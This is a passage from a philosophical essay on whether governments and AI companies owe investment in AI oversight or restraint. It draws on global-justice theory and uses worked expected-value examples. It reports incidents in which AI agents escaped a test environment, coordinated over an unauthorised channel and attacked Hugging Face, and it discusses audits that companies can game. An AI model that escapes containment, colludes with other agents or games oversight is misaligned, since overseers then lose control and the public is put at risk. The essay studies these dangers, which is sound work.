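This comes close to the duty that the contractualist argument supported, except in the order of spending. Under that argument, the ministry sets aside a share for preparation first, while here it meets urgent present needs first and prepares with what remains, which in a bad year may be nothing. Because a ministry can always find another urgent need, it could break the duty by never training anyone, even if none of its decisions looked wrong. It should therefore have to say what counts as urgent and when it will revisit the question.

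The freedom to wait also depends on having time left. If auditors take five years to train, the ministry has to keep some watch on how quickly AI is changing, or it won't know when another postponement would be too late. If it refuses to gather that evidence, it can't use uncertainty to justify waiting.

The official also may not use the patients as an excuse to spend the money on neither project. On any version of the view, it is hard to justify refusing incident reporting that costs little and helps patients this year. She must not destroy what others could use later either, for instance by deleting the hospitals' incident reports to save on storage, or by promising a company, in return for a cheaper filter, that the state will never inspect its models.

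## The view that restraint comes first

The more capable system will arrive only if somebody builds it, and the people building it could stop. So far the official has treated its arrival as a possibility she can only prepare for.

People who put restraint first think the first duty is to avoid building AI systems that nobody can oversee. They think investment in oversight could leave people worse off, because it can make it easier for companies to build such systems. Suppose a chemical company wants to open a plant in a town whose firefighters can't put out chemical fires. The town could refuse the plant, but instead it trains the firefighters, approves the plant because they are trained, and then finds that their foam doesn't work on that kind of fire. The town would have been better off with neither the training nor the plant.

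### A duty not to build

The most widely signed version of this view is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. Hardin (2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, alongside Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 names. One signatory stresses in Asia Times that the statement calls for a global ban, unlike a 2023 open letter that proposed a temporary pause.

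Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for such a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they think a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. Developers can't choose exactly what goals these systems end up with from training, and a mistake with a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. If they are right, the official's auditors could at best warn people not to go ahead.

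The duty of restraint doesn't depend on their confidence, though. A pilot who thinks his plane has a one in ten chance of crashing has to stay on the ground, even though the passengers would probably be fine. Those passengers at least chose to fly, whereas most of the people a superintelligence would threaten have no say in whether a company builds it.

This goes further than the view that companies owe oversight because they create the risk. On that view, a company without adequate oversight could still build a system as long as it didn't run it. But companies have to run a system to develop and test it, which can already be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes an investigation by the evaluator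 METR, which found that about 1,200 agents communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack. Investigators could work out afterwards what the agents had done, but that might not be possible with a more capable system.

Restraint would also solve the official's problem with her successor. If nobody builds the system, he won't need auditors to oversee it.

### Giving up power

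Gilabert mentions eliminating nuclear arsenals as a possible case of a dynamic duty to reduce one's own power, but he doesn't develop the idea.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a government with warheads can dismantle them, while a company that hasn't built a superintelligence has nothing comparable to dismantle. It can instead give up dynamic power, its ability to become able to build one. A company that merely skips a training run this year keeps its chips and staff, so it is still able to do the run next year. To reduce its power, it would have to do something harder to reverse, such as selling its chips or backing a law that lets a regulator block its training runs. So a voluntary pause can fulfil a standard duty not to cause harm, but a lasting ban comes closer to disarmament.

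Disarmament also gives up less than a ban on AI would in one respect, because warheads have no medical use. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He may be far too optimistic, but a ban that delayed even a few cures would harm people who are already ill. They could object to restraint for much the same reason that the official's patients object to losing their filter. An advocate of the ban can reply that today's AI might find many of these cures, and that nobody may risk everyone's lives to save some. The strength of that reply depends on how much medicine would gain from systems nobody can oversee.

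Gilabert's advice about detours allows for both concerns. If a step towards justice might also lead to catastrophe, he suggests looking for another way to serve the same goal. If there isn't one, he says, the less ambitious path may be preferable. Advocates of restraint think training auditors could be such a step. It might lead to effective oversight, or to a dangerous system that people trust because auditors have approved it.

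Even OpenAI now accepts a limited version of this view. In November 2026 it argued that a perfectly aligned system, one that shares human values, might still be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. But OpenAI also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, so it disagrees with the signatories about how close anyone can safely get to superintelligence.

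### When a check gives false assurance

The official valued the auditors at 12 units and the filter at 9. To get these figures, she assumed that auditors whose methods fail do no good and no harm. But those auditors may give false assurance, leading people who trust them to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. For example, a hospital might let the new system set drug doses because the system has passed an audit.

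On her earlier estimates, the chance that the system arrives (50 per cent), the methods don't work (70 per cent) and people rely on them anyway (40 per cent) is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.14

If that misplaced trust adds 50 units of harm, the expected loss is 0.14 × 50 = 7. The auditors are then worth 12 − 7 = 5, and she should buy the filter.

The 50 units are invented, like her other figures, but the filter comes out ahead whenever false assurance would add more than about 21 units. The calculation also assumes that people rely on bad methods as readily as on good ones. If auditors whose methods don't work discover this and say so six times out of ten, the expected loss falls to 2.8 and the auditors are worth 9.2, slightly more than the filter. So part of the training budget should probably pay people to try to fool the auditors.

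False assurance also makes it more useful to test the methods first. With a perfect trial, she would never rely on methods that don't work, so testing before choosing is still worth 18.3 units. Her best choice without a trial is now worth only 9, so the trial adds 9.3 units instead of 6.3.

An audit can give false assurance even when the auditors are competent. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify a report that would be hard to game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. If auditors check only the document the law requires, they could honestly approve it and still tell the public little about how the company behaves.

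### When a check encourages people to build

Auditors might also make the dangerous system more likely to arrive, even if nobody trusts them too much. A government may allow it because it can now inspect it, or investors may pay for it because customers will buy a product with a certificate. Leave false assurance aside, and let p be the chance that the system arrives once the ministry has auditors. Without auditors, the expected harm is 0.5 × 200 = 100. With them, it is 200p, less the 12 per cent of that harm that they avert on average (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). So they are worth

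100 − 0.88 × 200p = 100 − 176p

When p is still 0.5, this gives 12, as before. If p rises to 0.52, the auditors are worth about 8.5 and the filter is better. At 0.57, the auditors do slightly more harm than good.

Nobody can measure an effect of two percentage points, so she can neither rule it out nor assume it. A board or a parliament might stop a project after a frightening audit, and if that lowered p to 0.45, the auditors would be worth 20.8. But supporters of inspection, from the aviation leaders of 1926 to Brundage and colleagues, have themselves expected it to help an industry grow. That growth is a benefit if the audited systems are safe, but it is also what advocates of restraint fear.

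Oversight research can also speed up AI development. Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers, so a method like the one Elasky and colleagues tested could help a company train a more capable model as well as check one. Power meters in a data centre are a much safer investment in this respect, because measuring a company's electricity use doesn't make AI more capable.

The distinction between safety research and research that makes models more capable is hard to enforce inside a company. Anthropic has said that when it trains a model more capable than any before it, it won't use that model for the first 14 days for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Even an honest company could easily misjudge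 a project that serves both purposes.

Companies can also speed up the field by trying to set a good example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the strategy has worked overall. Mowshowitz doubts that it is worth the extra speed, since he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate. Amodei's argument holds only if those practices reduce the danger by more than the extra competition adds to it, and neither man measures that.

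### Who would hold the power to monitor

Besides the spying that Reuel and colleagues warn about, a government that can see what every large data centre is doing could use that power to favour one company. Other countries may see oversight as a way of keeping them behind. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei proposed slowing AI development while restricting China's access to advanced chips, the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused him of trying to preserve American monopoly power and exclude China from governing AI. The newspaper speaks for a rival government, but a neutral country could reasonably ask who would oversee the inspectors.

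The objection that monitoring concentrates control applies at least as strongly to restraint. An auditor needs access to companies that have agreed to open their records or that the law can compel. Enforcing a worldwide ban also requires finding people who hide what they do and having the power to stop them. Advocates of a ban may still think such powers are less dangerous than superintelligence, but they can't reject auditors on that ground alone.

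### What a halt would need

Most of those who could build advanced AI have rivals. A company that stops while its rivals continue loses business, and one of them may build the dangerous system anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

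Some companies may be in an easier position. Suppose a company gains 10 units if it and its rival both stop, nothing if it stops alone, and 6 if it carries on, whatever its rival does. It should stop if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to stop. Inspectors may be enough in this case, because they can give each company reason to trust the other. But if carrying on while the rival stops brings 12 units, each company does better by cheating, and somebody has to punish cheats as well as catch them. If inspectors catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time, the penalty must exceed 2.5 units to outweigh the 2 units gained by cheating.

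The main reply to advocates of restraint is that a halt, much like oversight, needs trained people, rights of access and methods of checking, because others will trust a halt only if somebody can verify it. Many advocates accept this. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development. Because the parties wouldn't trust one another, the agreement would rely on tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them.

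The two sides need only some of the same capacity. To verify a halt, inspectors have to establish that nobody is training a system above an agreed limit. To oversee a finished system, they also have to judge whether it is safe, which advocates of restraint think nobody may be able to do. An official who agrees with them could fund inspectors to track chips and computing, but not auditors to certify finished systems. Verification can also fail, and false assurance about a halt could let a secret project run for years.

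Some restraint requires very little checking on rivals. If building an AI system would wrong other people, a company ought to stop even if it can't tell what its rivals are doing, just as a shopkeeper mustn't sell poisoned meat even if the shop next door does. But that argument covers only what the company itself may do, and someone who wants restraint because it would keep people safe also has to consider who might build the system instead.

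A promise to stop when AI becomes too dangerous needs more oversight than an unconditional one. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model fails. Other developers would also learn of the danger. If the tests miss the danger, nobody pauses. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, and Mowshowitz asks how the company would find that out. Without a good way to tell, Anthropic could continue indefinitely without breaking its promise.

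The same difficulty arises in ending the Statement's ban, which would last until scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe. Persuading them would take research, and some of it may be the oversight research that also speeds up AI. A permanent ban would avoid this, but the Statement doesn't propose one.

Verification can't settle every disagreement about a halt either. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Better verification might answer the objection that a halt is infeasible, since he worries that authoritarian states would build AI first. It wouldn't answer the objection that a halt is undesirable, because he also thinks that AI brings great benefits and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, verification can't resolve the disagreement.

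### Promises to slow down in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Outside inspectors wouldn't have prevented this, since Anthropic changed the policy openly. Inspectors can check whether a company keeps a promise, but only a law or a contract can stop it from taking the promise back. Still, Anthropic would have had less reason to drop the pledge if it could have been sure its rivals would pause too.

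In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that society may need "the option to buy time", partly to strengthen oversight (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world doesn't yet have these tools (Fortune, 2026).

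The letter's signatories want people to become able to slow down, whether or not they later do so. In Gilabert's terms, that would be a dynamic duty to gain a power of restraint. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. People who want to stop now and people who only want the choice later could both support the letter, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

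OpenAI then slowed down without waiting for such tools. In August it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. So a company can restrain itself for a while without being able to check on its rivals, but it seems less likely to do so for years.

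Amodei published his first essay on pacing the same month. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He wants companies to keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks researchers can learn about the dangers from today's models, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. So for him, restraint is most valuable when people use the time to build oversight capacity.

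The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also thinks voluntary standards will work better if evaluators inside the companies can check them. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor, agreed that the industry should pace itself. But he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If a company did that, inspectors who checked only its releases would find that it had kept its promise to slow down, even if its research had not slowed.

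At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He also announced the 14-day wait, though he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. The training delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

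The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei's first essay proposed slowing to about 50, and objected, "You need to stop the car!" In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), written after Amodei's second essay, Häggström revised the figure to 85. He imagines six more generations of models once AI is improving itself, so a 14-day wait after each would add only 12 weeks. Even 90 days each would be no use if nobody could ever make such systems safe, but the number of days matters a great deal if researchers only need longer to study them, as Amodei believes.

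Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Nobody outside saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to start training. The newsletter accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors about it in October in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

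On the same day, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the limits. One measure OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It calculates its own figures from private internal code, so nobody outside the company can reproduce them. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare because each company uses different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore stay under such a limit by its own count while its models kept getting more capable.

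## Where the comparison with global justice breaks down

Training auditors and building the means to halt AI development are both attempts to gain abilities that nobody has yet. Gilabert developed his argument for a duty to gain such abilities with global poverty in mind. Applying it to AI is an inference he doesn't make, and its strength depends on how similar the two problems are.

### Gilabert's answer to the sceptics

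In *From Global Poverty to Global Equality* (2012), Gilabert argues that justice requires people to help end severe poverty everywhere, and that global equality is a reasonable aim even if nobody can fully achieve it soon. Many opponents accept that global equality would be better but call it unrealistic. He replies that people then have "dynamic duties", which are duties to make it more feasible.

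Gilabert set out much of the argument earlier, in *Global Justice and Poverty Relief in Nonideal Circumstances* (2008), where he responds to two objections. One is that duties of justice hold only among people who share a political community, and there is no global political community. Thomas Nagel, who defends a version of this objection, accepts a humanitarian duty to relieve poverty abroad but not a duty of justice that others may enforce. Gilabert agrees that people need institutions to settle who must give what to whom, but he thinks people must create them where they are missing, because "the duties antecede the institutions".

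The other objection is that people feel too little solidarity with distant strangers to make sacrifices for them. Gilabert answers that a person can have a duty without feeling moved to fulfil it. Weak solidarity makes poverty harder to end, but solidarity can grow. Reformers can also appeal to self-interest, since poverty abroad helps spread disease and closes off markets.

Gilabert suggests going step by step. A global parliament may be out of reach now, but regional bodies such as the European Union and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, could bring it closer. Protest can also help. After mass protests in 2001 and 2002, Argentina's government bargained much harder with foreign creditors and companies. Gilabert admits that nobody can be sure one reform will lead to the next, but he thinks the uncertainty is worth accepting because the present situation is certainly a moral catastrophe.

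### Macleod's guitars

The philosopher Colin Macleod agrees with most of this but objects to calling global equality especially demanding. He imagines inheriting a fine collection of guitars from his father and then learning that half of them belonged to another family. If he returns those, he loses something he loves, but it was never his. Macleod calls this a "mere sacrifice", whereas a real moral sacrifice means giving up something one is entitled to. If justice requires equality, most of what the rich would lose is like the returned guitars, and the excessive burden is the one existing inequality places on the poor.

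Gilabert accepted the distinction in his published reply and said that he and Macleod didn't really disagree. He doesn't think the rich are entitled to their surplus. He had in mind other moral losses, such as damage to family life, friendship or political self-government. A loss that people wrongly regard as unjust still matters, but only because they will resist it, which makes reform less feasible.

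The distinction is useful for AI because the burdens of oversight fall on different people. An AI company might say that it would lose its lead over its rivals if it opened its records. If nobody is entitled to expose the public to a system that outsiders can't check, losing that lead is a mere sacrifice. The official's patients, by contrast, have a good claim to protection from dangerous medical advice, so they make a real sacrifice if she trains auditors instead of buying the filter. Macleod's argument helps her answer the company's complaint but not the patients'.

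Macleod also accuses Gilabert of confusing whether people have a duty with whether it is wise to campaign for it now. During the American Civil War, justice required full political equality for Black Americans as well as an end to slavery. Racism made political equality unattainable at the time, so opponents of slavery may have been wise to press only for abolition. But the racists were still obliged to accept equality. Gilabert conceded that one clause of his test for human rights concerned political strategy and shouldn't have been a condition for having the right.

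Gilabert thinks political strategy is subject to morality. Thaddeus Stevens, a congressman who wanted full equality, didn't demand it because he wanted the amendment abolishing slavery to pass. Gilabert thinks this was morally right, because pressing for everything would probably have won nothing. The amendment also gave Congress the power to enforce it by law, which allowed for further progress toward equality. A minister who can't get a strong AI inspection law through parliament might do something similar by accepting a weak one that lets a regulator tighten the requirements later. The companies that blocked the strong law would still owe the public what that law would have required.

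### What carries over to AI

Governments have no international body that can inspect every advanced AI project. On Gilabert's view, this gives them a reason to set one up and doesn't release them from a duty to control such projects together. Political obstacles, such as a legislature's lack of interest or a company's influence over it, can also change, as they can with poverty. With both AI and poverty, a country that acts alone may bear the burden while others benefit, so part of the task is to get others to join.

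Self-interest should motivate people more to fund AI oversight than to fund poverty relief. A voter in a rich country can usually ignore hunger on another continent without suffering for it, but a dangerous AI system could harm her own family, which gives her a reason to pay for oversight if she believes in the danger.

In both cases, people can also mistake early progress for good evidence of eventual success. Lawford-Smith, in *Cosmopolitan Global Justice* (2011), criticises the philosopher Gillian Brock for this. Brock wants to stop rich countries from draining poor ones of health workers, and she points out that a code of conduct already exists and that the World Health Organization could supervise it. Lawford-Smith objects that the hard part is enforcement, and the organisation can't punish a country that breaks the code. Similarly, drafting standards for AI audits, or naming a body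 that could carry them out, doesn't show that anyone can make an unwilling company or country comply.

### People who haven't been born

A hungry person alive today can complain that others left her hungry, but some of the people the auditors might protect don't exist yet, and who they turn out to be may depend on what people do now. Derek Parfit observed that large policies affect who meets whom and when they conceive children, so a different policy would, after a few generations, have produced different people. Suppose a ministry trains no auditors, and sixty years later an unchecked AI system ruins a young woman's career and health. If the ministry had trained them, her parents might never have met. So if her life is still worth living, she can't say that the ministry's choice left her worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

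Whether the beneficiaries exist yet is a smaller difference between AI and poverty than it seems. Giving a hungry person food today helps someone who exists, but Gilabert's dynamic duties concern reforms that may take decades, and many of those who would benefit from a global parliament haven't been born. The official's case may even be easier, since most of the people threatened by an AI system that arrives in ten years are already alive.

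Parfit didn't think the problem lets people neglect those who come later. He imagined planners who can afford only one of two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a condition that harms the child, and treat it. The other would test women before they conceive, and advise those with a temporary condition that would cause a disability in the child to wait two months. They would then have a different child, without the disability. Parfit thought the two programmes equally worthwhile if each would mean a thousand fewer children born with a disability, although only the pregnancy tests would make any particular child better off.

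Gilabert can answer differently, because his test for principles, borrowed from Scanlon, considers the reasons that anyone in a certain position would have. Anyone alive when the system arrives will have a reason to want somebody to be able to check it, whoever their parents are, so the duty is owed to people in that position and not to named individuals. A critic can reply that it is odd for a woman to complain about the ministry's neglect if she would not exist without it. Non-identity therefore weakens the duty somewhat if the system is several generations away, but hardly at all if it is ten years away.

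### A goal that may be impossible, and that moves

We already know that severe poverty can be reduced. The World Bank estimates that the number of people in extreme poverty fell by more than a billion between 1990 and 2019. Gilabert cites Thomas Pogge's calculation that the global rich could end severe poverty by giving up 1.2 per cent of their yearly income for some years. That figure may be too optimistic, but money and political will are soft constraints. Oversight of much more capable AI might run into a hard constraint, which no amount of money or political will could overcome.

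Success in overseeing today's AI systems doesn't show that people will be able to oversee future ones. Lawford-Smith warns that the conditions that make the first steps towards a goal feasible may be missing later. For instance, several countries in the European Union had introduced carbon taxes, but the world as a whole has no governing body like the EU's. Similarly, people can often check a chatbot's medical advice because doctors understand medicine at least as well as the chatbot does, but that wouldn't help with a system whose reasoning no doctor could follow.

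Gilabert's reason for accepting uncertainty is also weaker here. He can say that doing nothing about poverty is certain to be terrible, so even a doubtful reform is worth trying. The official can't be certain that a future without trained auditors would be terrible, because the dangerous system may never arrive. She is uncertain about the harm as well as the remedy, which weakens the duty to build a full inspectorate more than the duty to find out whether inspection could work.

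Even if people can build the capacity to oversee AI, it might not last. Gilabert asks of any institution both whether people can create it and whether it would last. He thinks a scheme that ends severe poverty would last fairly easily, because it would be cheap and its moral purpose would be easy to see. AI oversight may be harder to sustain than to create. A village that builds a school can teach in it for decades, but methods for inspecting one kind of AI system may be useless on its successor.

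Suppose the ministry trains 10 auditors a year, and a quarter of its existing auditors' skills go out of date each year. If it measures its capacity in up-to-date auditors, the amount C changes from one year to the next like this:

C next year = 0.75 × C this year + 10

Capacity grows quickly at first, then slows, and never exceeds 40, because at 40 the ministry loses as much skill each year as it gains, 10 auditors' worth. If AI changes fast enough that half the skills go out of date each year, the limit is 20. A ministry that needs 60 must train more people each year or teach them skills that last longer, because waiting won't raise the limit.

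These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a difference between the two kinds of duty. Gilabert says that a duty to end severe poverty has a target and a cut-off point, after which people have fulfilled it. A duty to be able to oversee AI has no such point while AI keeps improving, so it requires ongoing work.

Depreciation also affects when to start. If auditors' expertise loses a quarter of its value each year, ten auditors who finish training five years before they are needed will be worth only about 2.4 newly trained ones when the system arrives. That weakens the case for training people very early, although training takes time and so can't be left too late. The ministry should probably begin with whatever ages most slowly, such as a legal right to enter a company's premises, which may still be useful when everything the first inspectors knew about AI is out of date.

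### When half is worth less than nothing

If a government sets out to feed a million hungry people and feeds half of them, it has done about half the good it intended. Gilabert relies on this when he says that any decisive step towards ending poverty is obligatory, even if poverty remains, provided the step doesn't impose unreasonable burdens. But oversight of AI that only half works may be worse than none, because it could give people false assurance.

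Amartya Sen argues against theories of perfect justice by pointing out that someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer either to a mixture, even though the mixture looks more like the red. Gilabert replies that closeness depends on which features matter, and a drinker who cares about consistency of taste has no reason to think the mixture is close to either. The same point applies to oversight, where what matters most is that people trust a system only as much as it deserves. A small team of auditors who can say exactly what they haven't checked may therefore be closer to good oversight than a large team that misses half the dangers and doesn't know it.

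The value of partial oversight also depends on which part is missing. Inspectors who can thoroughly examine one company out of two are like the government that feeds half the hungry, although developers might move their riskiest work to the uninspected company. Inspectors who visit both companies but notice only half the dangers in each are more likely to mislead people. The official therefore has a reason to start with a narrow task her staff can do reliably, such as checking one data centre's records, before she promises the public anything broader.

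Poverty relief can also do harm. Aid to a corrupt government can keep it in power, and Gilabert agrees that giving such governments large amounts of money is no solution. But sending too little food to a hungry village doesn't usually make anyone hungrier, whereas sending too few competent inspectors into a dangerous laboratory might make an accident more likely.

### Whose power grows

Gilabert's definition of a dynamic duty doesn't strictly cover today's researchers, because they would mostly be giving power to others, such as auditors who are now at school. The workers in Gilabert's example campaigned for the vote and then used it themselves.

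That is less of an obstacle than it looks. In the 2008 article he also argues that everyone should have the political power to take part effectively in shaping the institutions that affect their human rights. People who lack this power often need help from those who have it, so he must think that people can have a duty to make others more powerful. A researcher could have a similar duty to increase other people's power rather than her own.

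But the two cases differ in who receives the power. Poor people who gain political influence can use it to protect themselves, but when a ministry trains auditors, the power goes to experts rather than directly to the people in danger. The experts are supposed to use it on the public's behalf, but may instead protect the companies or themselves. Gilabert allows arrangements that leave some people out if a more inclusive one would do much less to protect everyone's rights, though he treats inclusion as the default and wants any exclusion to be temporary where possible. Few patients could examine the inside of an AI system, so some reliance on experts is unavoidable. Whoever creates the auditors' power would then also owe the public a way to question their findings and dismiss bad auditors, a duty the workers didn't have when they fought for their own vote.

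### Who made the problem

Pogge argues that rich countries help impose trade rules and other international arrangements that foreseeably and avoidably keep many people in poverty. For example, these arrangements let whoever seizes power in a country sell its oil and borrow in its name, which gives people a reason to stage coups. If he is right, rich countries violate the negative duty not to harm, which most people take more seriously than a duty to help.

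Pogge's critics dispute his claim that the global order harms the poor. Rawls traced the wealth of nations mainly to their own political culture and institutions. Mathias Risse argues that Pogge's claim is hard to defend without qualification, because people have become much less poor over the past two centuries. Pogge replies that the current order should be compared with a fairer one that governments could have set up, not with the past. He adds that differences between poor countries don't show that the global order is blameless, just as differences between pupils in a class don't show that their teacher has no effect.

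Gilabert (2005), in *The duty to eradicate global poverty*, does not need to settle the dispute, because he holds that causing poverty is sufficient but not necessary for a duty of justice to relieve it.

It is clear who builds advanced AI systems, which makes the case against developers much simpler than Pogge's case against rich countries, at least once a system has hurt somebody. But this doesn't directly show that developers owe investment in oversight. A duty not to harm requires them not to expose people to a dangerous system, and they can comply by not building it. Rich countries can't comply so easily, since they can hardly withdraw from the world economy, and poor countries would suffer if they did. So this difference strengthens developers' duties but makes them partly duties to refrain from building dangerous systems.

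It helps less in the official's case. Her ministry didn't build the system, so if she has a duty to provide the auditors, it is the kind of duty Gilabert thinks people can have to help strangers. She could press the companies to pay, but if they refuse, she can't tell the public that the duty was theirs alone.

### Getting another chance

When a campaign against poverty fails, people can try again. Suppose each attempt at some reform has a 30 per cent chance of success, and the attempts don't affect one another. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is then about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). The real chance is probably higher, because reformers learn from their failures. Gilabert's advice to experiment with institutions and keep criticising the results makes sense under these conditions. If the first serious failure of oversight leaves nobody able to correct the system, there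 is only one attempt, and the chance of success stays at 30 per cent.

Efforts against poverty can be tried again after they fail, but many of the people they were meant to help die in the meantime. Gilabert put the number of people killed by poverty at 18 million a year in 2008, which should make anyone hesitate to call poverty the less urgent problem on the grounds that it leaves time to try again.

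Most AI failures will also leave time for another attempt. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, and investigators have already reconstructed what escaped AI agents did. Irreversibility strengthens the duty only for systems that could take away people's ability to respond, and people disagree about how likely those are. Since there may be no time to build oversight after such systems arrive, irreversibility supports building it beforehand, but it also supports not building the systems. If the official gets only one attempt, she should make sure her auditors have already failed many times on systems where failure does little damage, and she should be much more willing to make a company wait.

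### Saving for later generations

Rawls's just savings principle seems at first to suit AI better, because it concerns what people owe to later generations. Rawls asks people to choose a rate of saving without knowing which generation they belong to. In his later version, they choose the rate they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Because they might live when a dangerous AI system exists, they would want earlier generations to have prepared for it. But they might also live earlier, so they would refuse to give up everything for that preparation. They would therefore choose a moderate rate of saving, which rises as a society becomes richer.

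An argument based on Rawls's just savings principle avoids much of the non-identity problem, since nobody has to show that a particular later person is worse off. But the principle requires saving only until a society has firmly established just institutions. After that, the society has only to preserve them, and net saving may fall to zero. If oversight capacity keeps going out of date, preserving what an earlier generation set up won't leave anyone able to oversee the next system.

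Rawls's principle also applies to generations as wholes, so it doesn't determine whether the saving should come from a company that builds AI, a ministry or a hospital. A society could satisfy it by taking the money from the official's patients while the companies paid nothing, unless another principle of justice ruled that out. The principle also depends on there being later generations to inherit what people save. Saving a steady share each year suits a need that grows slowly, but it may leave a society badly unprepared for a sudden danger.

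### Climate duties

Climate change has more in common with AI. In both, identifiable activities create the danger, much of the harm comes later, and one country's efforts can fail because others don't join in. Caney (2014), in *Two Kinds of Climate Justice*, distinguishes sharing the burdens fairly from avoiding the harm. The first starts with working out each party's share, and the second with working out what would prevent the harm and then who is able to do it.

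Simon Caney also argues that some people have a duty to get others to comply with theirs. Emitters have to cut their emissions, but a government may have to get them to do so by punishing those who refuse, making clean energy cheaper or changing what people regard as acceptable. The duty to get others to comply falls on those with the power to do it, whether or not they caused the problem.

This account describes the official better than Gilabert's account of dynamic duties does. Training auditors is a way to get companies to meet their own duty not to expose people to dangerous systems. The official's duty is to influence others, so it doesn't matter that the power she expands is someone else's. This account also explains why a ministry that has never built an AI system should pay for inspectors, without implying that the ministry takes over the companies' responsibility.

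Caney combines the idea that polluters should pay for climate change with the idea that those who can afford to pay should. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that this view doesn't distinguish emissions that are hard to avoid from those that are easy to avoid, and that it asks very little of the poor even when they created the costs. Both objections would matter more for AI. A family that burns coal to keep warm has an excuse that a company training an advanced model lacks. A small company with a dangerous system can't reasonably ask to be excused because it has no money, since it can keep the system switched off even if it can't pay for an audit.

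The official also can't take a rule about burdens from climate ethics and apply it to AI in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* describes the view that anyone dividing the burdens of climate change ends up relying on more general values, such as a right to a decent standard of living. The same seems true of AI. Whether it is fair to ask her patients to wait for their filter depends on what people are owed in health care, which no theory of AI oversight can settle.

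The climate comparison fails mainly because emitters know how to comply. Governments have argued over whether to limit warming to 1.5 degrees or 2, but a power station can help meet either target by burning less coal, and someone can measure the reduction. An AI company may want to comply but have no way to find out whether its system is safe. The official can't make the company meet a standard that nobody knows how to check, so she would first have to help develop one that people can check.

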